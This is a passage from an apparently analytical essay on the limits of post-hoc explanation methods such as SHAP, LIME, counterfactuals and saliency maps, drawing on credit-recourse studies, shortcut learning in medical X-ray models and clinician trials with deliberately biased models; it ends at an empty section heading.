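The proof constructs a model with any chosen attributions and any chosen behaviour near *x*. It gives each $g_j$ the chosen behaviour near *x*, then raises or lowers $g_j$ far from *x* until its average differs from $g_j(x_j)$ by the chosen attribution. Because the method is linear and complete, feature *j*'s attribution must equal that difference. The same attributions can therefore accompany a response that rises, falls or stays flat near *x*. The proof assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave one way near *x* and another way elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, and that the reference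 population includes cases outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns. Unlike the collinearity theorem of Caraker and colleagues, this result requires neither retraining nor correlated features.

The theorem implies that a refused applicant seeking recourse cannot safely infer from the sign of a feature's attribution which way to change that feature. Nor can a developer checking for shortcuts safely infer from the size of an attribution whether the model responds to a feature such as a hospital tag. A feature can receive a large attribution because of how the model behaves on inputs far from this case, even if the output does not change with it near this case. It can also receive zero attribution when the model responds to it sharply.

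### When a feature that matters scores zero

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example of a misleading SHAP score of zero in a model with two yes-or-no features, where all four combinations are equally common.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, as long as feature 1 stays at 1. Only a change in feature 1 can therefore affect it. Fixing feature 1 alone raises the average output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so SHAP gives zero to feature 1 and 0.25 to feature 2. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in models whose outputs change smoothly, so the problem isn't limited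 to small tables. A separate paper, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, proposes a modified definition of the scores to deal with such cases.

Averaging SHAP values over many cases does not necessarily show whether a model uses a feature. Practitioners often drop a feature if the average size of its SHAP values across a dataset is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model where a feature's SHAP value is zero for every case that can occur in the data, although the feature clearly affects the output. SHAP combines feature values from different people, and some of these combinations never occur in reality. In the SHAP calculation, the model's outputs for these impossible cases can exactly cancel the feature's effect on the real ones.

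Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the dataset separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that the cases to be explained also include unrealistic combinations of feature values. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for all of these cases, the model's output does not depend on that feature. They also prove that if a feature's average KernelSHAP value on the shuffled data is small, dropping the feature will have only a small effect, even if KernelSHAP estimates the true SHAP values badly. So a SHAP calculation can support a firm conclusion, provided that someone has proved that it answers the question being asked.

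### What an explanation rules out

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover plain gradients, counterfactuals or anchors. The framework of Günther and colleagues does, and it begins with what the reader already knows. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the model might be, for instance all decision trees with at most five levels of splits. Seeing the output for a case $x_0$ narrows this to the functions that give the same output, and seeing an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ narrows it again:

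$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Some methods allow several valid explanations of the same case. For these methods, the second set contains every function for which the given explanation would be valid.

The second set can be smaller without the explanation being informative. A decision tree's output is constant within each of its regions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero excludes only trees with a split exactly at that point, which is of no use to the reader. Günther and colleagues therefore imagine drawing a random sample of other cases and listing all the combinations of outputs that each set of functions could produce on them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing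 a sample on which $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ allows fewer combinations than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Otherwise, the reader learns nothing new about the model's outputs on other cases.

An explanation meets this very weak requirement if it rules out anything at all in a tiny region around $x_0$. The common methods still fail to meet it when the model could be arbitrarily complex.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
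|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on how steep it is | a function with limits on both its steepness and how fast the steepness changes |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with no exceptions | – | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
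| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The negative results share the idea that a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy the explanation by changing only in places too small for a random sample to hit. For gradients, a tiny wiggle at $x_0$ can produce any slope there without affecting the output anywhere else. Günther and colleagues show that gradients determine a linear model completely, but become uninformative once the model may have wiggles too small to notice. SHAP values also depend on the model's average and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. But a deep tree can put every sampled case in a region so small that it contains none of those points. The tree can then take any outputs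 on the sample while keeping the same SHAP values. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't help.

Anchors and counterfactuals each report something definite about a model's decisions, but they may reveal little about how it treats similar cases. An anchor that holds for 95% of cases has 5% exceptions, which could include everyone who closely resembles the applicant. A counterfactual gives the decision at one point, and the decision may differ if the amount is a pound higher or lower. The nearest counterfactual is much better because every point closer to the original case must get the same decision as that case.

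Software usually finds counterfactuals with a search that does not guarantee the nearest one. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the smallest change that flips a neural network's decision is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large instance. The problem can be solved efficiently for one restricted kind of decision diagram. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that most exact explanation problems are intractable in general, but sometimes manageable when the explanation is short or the model is limited in complexity.

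### Are real models simple enough?

One reply is that these theorems concern the worst case, and no lender sets out to train a model with invisible wiggles. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar, who has written a book on SHAP, argues that failure cases alone do not show that a method does more harm than good, just as one electric shock does not show that toasters do more harm than good. Molnar adds that SHAP gives sensible results on simple models. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Plotting these values against the feature for many people recovers the slope. For a model that adds up one curve per feature, the plots recover each curve.

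This is compatible with the negative result for sums of one-feature trees. Anyone who draws a line through the plotted points makes an extra assumption about the model, usually a reasonable one, that the curve does not jump between them. Günther and colleagues also count only what the reader can exclude with certainty, and leave arguments from high probability to future work. Thousands of consistent explanations could still be good evidence without providing certainty.

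Every real model has limited complexity, so the positive results formally apply, but the result for limited depth offers no practical reassurance about a credit model that adds up 500 trees with six levels each. Such a model is equivalent to a single tree with at most 3,000 levels. The proof uses a sample with more cases than the tree has end points, and a tree of that depth could have up to 2<sup>3000</sup> of them.

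*$\phi$-Table* (2025) reports 100 simulations with known feature roles, in which features with high SHAP importance often had no clear direction of effect. Most of these mismatches involved features with little evidence of any direction, such as those that mattered only through an interaction with other features. This is mildly reassuring for features with plain upward or downward effects.

The results are much worse for explaining what a person could do to change a decision. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores for each refused applicant. They then checked whether changing any one of these features, within limits such as age being fixed, could lead to approval. For a logistic regression on 5,842 applicants from a dataset published by FICO, a credit-scoring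 company, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no feature that could lead to approval if changed alone.

This is partly due to the model, since 22.2% of refused applicants could not get approval by any change and another 36.8% needed to change at least two features together. The remaining 41.0% could have succeeded with a single change. SHAP's list included a useful feature for just over half of them, and LIME's for fewer than one in five. On a small German dataset, the SHAP lists for a logistic regression never included a useful feature, although 74.2% of refused applicants could have succeeded with a single change.

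Logistic regression is one of the simplest credit models, and SHAP correctly gives the direction of each feature's effect. The lists failed because they ranked features by their contribution to the score, and a large contribution may come from a feature that the applicant can't change, or can't change enough to cross the threshold. Removing fixed features from the lists helped only a little on the FICO data, where 70.3% of SHAP's lists still contained nothing useful. So premise 2 can't be defended here by replying that real models are simple, though that reply does answer some of the stranger counterexamples.

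Cheon and colleagues also found behaviour close to that of model B in a boosted-tree model trained on a larger dataset. For one applicant with a monthly income of $4,100, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a fall of at least $581. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Cutting this to 66% would have led to approval, but cutting it to 55% would not, and approval became possible again only below about 50%. An applicant who saw "credit utilisation" on a list of reasons could work hard to reduce it and still be rejected because the new figure fell between the two approval ranges.

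### Asking the model directly

All of these questions have a direct answer for anyone who can run the model: change the input and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can outperform more complicated attribution methods. The responsiveness score of Cheon and colleagues is a worked version of this. For each feature, it is the share of permitted changes that would lead to approval:

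$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\mid a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here $A_j(x)$ is the set of changes the person could make to feature *j*, including any knock-on effects on other features. In one of the paper's examples, a rejected 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

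When a feature has too many possible values to test them all, Cheon and colleagues sample 500. If at least 1% of the permitted changes would lead to approval, the chance that all 500 samples miss them is at most 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. A score of zero is therefore good evidence that changing this feature alone will rarely help, although the sample could miss a narrow range of successful values.

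A responsiveness score is itself a post-hoc explanation, so these results are evidence against using general-purpose attributions to answer specific questions, not against post-hoc explanation in general. A single summary may also be the wrong format. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no attribution method can always point to a helpful change while also giving similar explanations to similar people. If a model approves only people with very low or very high values of some feature, the best advice must flip from "decrease" to "increase" somewhere between the two, so two nearly identical applicants will get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues suggest, among other options, letting an explanation contain several attributions.

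Direct queries also have limits. Each query tests only particular inputs, and the number of combinations grows quickly when several features can change together (23 features make 253 pairs). The user has to think of the right question, which is hard for a developer looking for a fault that nobody suspects. A query also shows only how the model would respond to a different application, not whether raising a person's income would actually make them more likely to repay.

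Access is the larger obstacle for people affected by decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, want lenders and other decision-makers to let these people test the model on a limited set of inputs of their own choosing. If a lender has recorded the wrong employment status, rerunning the model with the right one shows whether the mistake changed the outcome. Standard explanations give weaker grounds for a challenge. LIME might indicate, for example, that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which seems absurd to the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the applicant's intuition is right and LIME's formula fits the model well, this only shows that the model's estimate is wrong for some similar case, so the refusal itself could still be correct.

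### What a high-risk use would need

Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations need to come with further information about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change. For example, a lender might tell an applicant who was refused at an income of £30,000 that the model would accept them at £45,000. This counterfactual alone does not show whether the model would accept them at £44,000 or £46,000. Suppose the model refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.50, and the lender adds that the applicant's risk at £45,000 would be 0.30 and can never change by more than 0.02 for each £1,000 of income if nothing else changes. The risk would then stay at or below 0.50 from £35,000 to £55,000, so the applicant could aim for £45,000 knowing that the model would still accept them if their income were up to £10,000 higher or lower.

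Testing many inputs can suggest a limit on how fast the model's output changes, but the output may change faster between the tested inputs. A guarantee requires either a mathematical check of the trained model or a training method that enforces the limit. Enforcing it during training is not a purely post-hoc measure, but it need not make the model inherently interpretable, since the output of a very large network can also change slowly.

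The guarantee an explanation needs depends on the reader's question. An applicant needs to know the range over which the advice holds, which for an anchor or a nearest counterfactual requires proof that the range contains no exceptions. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a feature at all needs a guarantee more like the shuffling theorem. Even a true guarantee can be too weak. In examples from Létoffé and colleagues, a model's output changes slowly as its inputs vary, yet its only relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero. For severe risks, it seems reasonable to ask whoever supplies the explanation to state the conclusion it supports, the cases in which that conclusion holds, and how they verified it.

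Günther and colleagues prove their results only for tabular data, and limits on steepness are harder to interpret for scans or text, where a meaningful change rarely corresponds to a change in one input. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical guarantee for any attribution method and test it on images and language. They use random samples to estimate how likely the prediction is to stay the same when the model sees more features in addition to those the explanation selected. A high probability would support the claim that the selected features are usually enough for the prediction. The test could still miss a small part of a scan that reverses the diagnosis, because random samples would seldom include it.

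## Finding hidden defects in medical imaging models

A developer who explains a diagnostic model before release hopes to notice a shortcut, as in the husky experiment, and fix the model before its errors affect patients. The explanation only has to raise a suspicion that the developer can test, but in a medical image the shortcut may be something nobody thought to look for.

### How shortcuts get into medical images

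Many shortcuts come from the way hospitals treat patients. For example, doctors often treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain to let the air out. According to *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), popular X-ray datasets often include images taken after treatment, with the drain in view. Drains are easier to recognise than a collapsed lung, so a model may learn to detect them instead. It will then score well on test images from the same dataset but do worst on untreated patients, the ones it is supposed to find.

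*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other sources, including scanner artefacts, hospital workflows and demographic imbalances. Some signals are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although experts could see no sign of race in them.

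*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of a model's accuracy came from such signals, using models trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. The paper reports accuracy as AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). From the image alone, one model identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.00, and another detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

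To find out what explained the AUC of 0.78, the researchers picked test patients without fractures who resembled the patients with fractures. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76). It fell to 0.67 when they also matched on weight, pain and recent falls. When they added hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, so the model had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures themselves.

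Later papers often cite this as a model that relied on scanner type, but the matching controlled for many variables at once, so it can't show how much the scanner contributed. The design also favoured shortcuts, because the fracture model received each X-ray as ten numbers summarising the main differences between images, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on another group's fracture model, which zoomed in on the hip joint at high resolution. That model scored 0.99 with and without matching, though they had fewer variables to match on.

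A shortcut can do harm even when the signal is medically relevant. If a model's score partly reflects signs that the patient has fallen, a radiologist who already knows about the fall will count it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap.

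### What explanations revealed about COVID-19 models

The best evidence for the developer's route comes from models from early in the pandemic. Developers had often taken all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all their negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They took 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites, and all the negative ones from a single US hospital. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

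That result showed that something was wrong, and DeGrave and colleagues used two kinds of explanation to find out what. They made saliency maps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed the side markers too.

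The researchers then edited images to test whether the features highlighted by the maps affected the model's predictions. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Both shifts were far larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. The maps had also highlighted patients' shoulders, which were higher in the frame in the positive images. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold.

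This is a real success, although DeGrave and colleagues had help that a developer may lack. They knew how the datasets were put together, had already seen the models fail on outside data, and knew of an earlier pneumonia model that had relied on text in X-rays. The signals were also visible. The study had no comparison group of developers working without maps, so it can't show how much sooner the maps revealed the fault.

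### Planted signals that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, where the developer does not know what to look for. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of dogs. In each dataset they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the images of a single class. In the bone-age data, for example, every image in the pre-puberty class got the tag.

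They needed to be sure that the resulting models relied on the signal. Let $x^{+}$ be image $x$ with the signal added, and let $j$ be the class that had the signal in training. Then

$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr\bigl(f(x^{+})=j \,\bigm|\, f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

This score is the share of images that move into class $j$ when the signal is added, among clean images that the model had put in another class. Adebayo and colleagues called a model defective if the score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They left out models in between, so the study covers only severe defects.

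They then compared saliency maps from the two kinds of model, using an index of visual similarity where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table shows the range across four saliency methods for the bone-age models.

| Measure | Maps compared | Desired result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Defective model's map of an image with the signal, against a map showing only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
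| Cause for concern | Defective and normal models' maps of images without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Defective and normal models' maps of images with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

If the developer already suspects the tag and inspects an image that has one, the map will usually highlight it. The maps missed the blur, however, even in images that contained it. False alarms were also common. The normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map showing only the tag, although these models ignored the tag. A developer who trusted those maps might discard a sound model.

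The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which means that the defective model's maps looked different from the normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown signal. That seems right in practice, since a developer usually has no normal model to compare against, and two normal models trained from different random seeds may also produce different maps.

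The other kinds of explanation had a similar limitation. When the user tested the tag and the stripes as concepts, TCAV detected both and raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it missed the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the regions of the hand that a radiologist inspects, the defective models' scores looked normal. Ranking training images by influence exposed a signal only if the user began from a test image that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues also tried software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in 25% of examples.

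They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal, while others had no warning. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
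|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning tended to reject the defective model. Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations rated it 3, which is neither approval nor rejection. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure, and a hospital should too, because a neutral rating doesn't stop a release. But people who saw only predictions rated the model 4, so the explanations had some effect. Influential images seem to have made people more distrustful in general, since people who saw them also rated the normal model 3. None of this involved radiologists or X-rays, and an expert might notice an odd tag sooner.

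### Information in explanations that people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the three measures are difficult to interpret. When they applied the known-signal measure to heat maps of pure noise, the maps scored 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. They replaced the measures with a test of whether a classifier can identify a defective model from an explanation.

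The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the planted signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each signal, the experiment used 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and its score is its accuracy on the explanations of the remaining 60. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

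| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

For the 3D shapes, the classifier was almost always right even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person. So at least part of the failure in the 2022 study may come from people's difficulty reading the maps, which is a problem for premise 3, rather than from the maps themselves.

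This result is of limited help to a developer because the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same defect, so the signal was unknown only to the people looking at the maps. Anyone able to build those 70 models must already have the signal in mind, and could add it to some images and check whether the predictions change. Ready-made detectors for common shortcuts, such as drains and side markers, might still be useful for screening if the result holds for medical images.

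### Whether a heat map points to the disease

Hospitals often judge a saliency map by whether it highlights the abnormality. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten chest findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings as the human benchmark. The researchers scored the saliency methods and the benchmark group on overlap with the reference (the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either) and on hit rate, which is how often the single most important point fell inside the reference outline.

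Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions (76.2%), and Grad-CAM generally did worse on small or irregular findings. It beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, including consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material. The comparison used only images in which the model had found the abnormality, so missed diagnoses don't explain the gap. Saporta and colleagues suspect the gap arises because the maps are coarse. When a 14-by-14 grid is stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels across.

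A model can also be accurate while its map is poor. The model recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the point that the map marked as most important fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues explain why such a result is ambiguous. The model may have used the wrong part of the image, in which case the map is a correct warning. The map may instead be wrong about a model that used the right part, which could lead the developer to reject a good model, or both the model and the map may be at fault.

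Highlighting the right area doesn't prove that a map is faithful to the model either. A map that only traces conspicuous shapes will often highlight a large abnormality, whatever the model relied on. Even a faithful map can't separate a disease from a shortcut in the same place, such as a chest drain in the space where the trapped air collects. Shortcuts such as blur or a scanner's texture cover the whole image, including the diseased area.

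Developers still rely on this kind of check. For *PulmoX-Net*, a recent chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and judged that 95% matched the expected region at least partly, while 9% showed attention to visible artefacts. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review left out the errors, where a shortcut is most likely to show. It also mainly measured plausibility, meaning whether the maps looked right to clinicians. It would be worth editing the artefacts out of the 9% and rerunning the model to see whether its predictions change. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. It found that attribution maps tended to improve clinicians' impressions but had a less clear effect on their decisions.

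### Generated images and internal features

Newer methods try to find shortcuts that a saliency map would miss. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to add a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy much the same. They added one disease at a time to X-rays with normal reports and ran four public models on the results. In all four, adding one disease raised the predictions for others that they had not added. The models seem to have learned, in part, that sick patients tend to have several things wrong with them. A saliency map would probably not raise suspicion here, because it would highlight a real abnormality in the chest.

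However, the generator also makes mistakes. For most other diseases that Cooke and colleagues requested, 35–50% of the generated images showed an enlarged heart, so a model that reported an enlarged heart was often right. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but they saw no real X-rays for comparison. The edits may also contain changes that models can detect but people cannot see.

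Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited images. In internal tests, its AUC was 3–19% higher than that of a model trained only on the real images, and in external tests it improved on five of six diseases. But each edited image had only one added disease, and the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. That could be more dangerous than the original fault for a patient with both pneumonia and heart failure.

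Researchers can also look for shortcuts inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used one to flag spurious features automatically in a chest X-ray model, then penalised the model during training for relying on them. On a dataset with a built-in confounder, the model reached the highest possible accuracy for the patient group on which it did worst. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) similarly traces bias from annotations on X-rays to particular components of the network.

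Automatic flagging matters because the developer no longer has to name the signal first, the step at which TCAV failed. It still works only if the autoencoder has a feature for the shortcut, and one success with a strong confounder is limited evidence that it would find faint ones. Only the search counts as post-hoc explanation, not the retraining. Fel and colleagues warn that training against an internal detector can leave the information in the network in a form the detector can no longer detect. In most of their experiments, a refitted detector could find it again, so a developer should repeat the search after retraining.

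### Tests that need no explanation

The most familiar alternative is to test the model on data from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues first saw the COVID-19 models fail this way, before they made any maps. But this test can miss shortcuts that are present in the data from different hospitals. In both of their datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so a model could exploit that difference in either. Some of the performance that remained on the external data may therefore have been spurious too.

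Comparing error rates between subgroups can expose a shortcut that the overall error rate hides. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with a pneumothorax, of whom 80 have chest drains. The model detects 76 of those 80, but only 8 of the 20 without drains. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, which looks acceptable, but it misses 60% of the patients without drains, who still need treatment. This comparison requires a record of who has a drain, but no explanation of the model. Such records are often missing. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public X-ray datasets lacked the scanner and hospital variables that their matched test required.

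Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to respond only to an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. Tests with these models found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents software that screens large collections and flags images for people to check. These tools can prevent a defect rather than find it later, but the shortcut tests cover only features that someone has thought to check.

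The most direct way to check whether a model relies on a suspected signal is to edit that signal in the images. Adebayo and colleagues used one such test, the spurious score, to determine which of their models were defective. The availability of these tests limits what explanations can add. A developer who already suspects a tag can paste it into a few hundred images and see whether the model's output changes. This is more reliable than a saliency map, which may highlight the tag even if the model ignores it. When the developer suspects nothing, the explanations in the 2022 study rarely helped.

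Explanations still have a narrower use. They can suggest a visible signal that nobody had considered, which researchers can then confirm or rule out by editing the image. The clearest example is the position of the shoulders in the COVID-19 X-rays. Few people would have thought to test it, and testing on data from another hospital could have missed the problem because the same difference in position was present there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their results support requiring it alongside external, subgroup and editing tests, but heat maps that show no defect don't justify skipping any of those tests.

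## Helping clinicians catch a model's errors

Tests before release can remove many defects, but even a good model will be wrong about some patients. Clinicians then have to notice the mistake during treatment, when they are too busy to edit the scan and rerun the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Such explanations protect patients only if they lead clinicians to make better decisions (premise 3) and those decisions prevent harm (premise 4).

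### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A model's advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or override it.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Good advice used | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

Reliance is appropriate when clinicians use the good advice and catch the errors.

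Most studies report only accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Let *a* be the share of cases where the advice is right, and let $f_{\text{right}}$ and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ be the shares of right and wrong advice that clinicians follow. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, where overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer,

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,f_{\text{right}}+(1-a)(1-f_{\text{wrong}})$$

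Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. Without explanations, clinicians follow 85% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice, so they get 765 + 60 = 825 diagnoses right. With explanations, they follow 92% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, so they get 828 + 30 = 858 right. Accuracy rises from 82.5% to 85.8%, and the explanations would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy. But the number of patients misdiagnosed because a clinician followed wrong advice rises from 40 to 70.

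If a new scanner then cut the model's accuracy to 60%, clinicians who responded to its advice as before would be right 75% of the time without explanations and 67% with them. In this example, explanations raise clinicians' average accuracy only when the model is right more than about 81% of the time. A study therefore needs to include enough wrong advice to measure how clinicians respond to it, and to report those results separately.

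### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a faulty model. Their 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. Each participant read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. The participants judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

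Clinicians were about 73% accurate on the two vignettes that came without AI advice (HealthDay, 2023). Another six came with a model's estimates for the three diagnoses, and in three of these Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased the model. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map over the X-ray as well as the estimates, and 231 to see the estimates alone, according to The Hospitalist.

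| Advice | Change from the 73% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |

The heat maps added 1.5 points when the model was sound, but they did not help clinicians recover from the 11.3-point fall when it was biased, even though the fault was visible in the maps. For the model biased by age, they highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which have no bearing on pneumonia. In an example published by the University of Michigan, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, although the map plainly highlighted irrelevant areas.

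Premise 1 seems to have held here, and the map contained a usable clue. But to use it, a clinician had to realise that bright bones indicated bone density, that bone density indicated age, and that the model was using age in place of evidence from the lungs. In Jabbour's view, clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

These results also show how average accuracy can hide the danger. If a model without heat maps raises clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points when it is sound and lowers it by 11.3 points when it is biased, it still improves the average as long as biased advice makes up less than about a fifth of cases. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy could be satisfied with a model that repeatedly misled clinicians about patients over 80.

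The experiment was a survey, and each clinician saw biased advice only three times. A clinician who used the same model for months might learn that it overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people, but only if they found out which diagnoses had been wrong. But half of the AI advice in the survey came from biased models and the biases were crude, which should have made them easier to notice than the faults of a real product.

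### Studies that compared explained and unexplained advice

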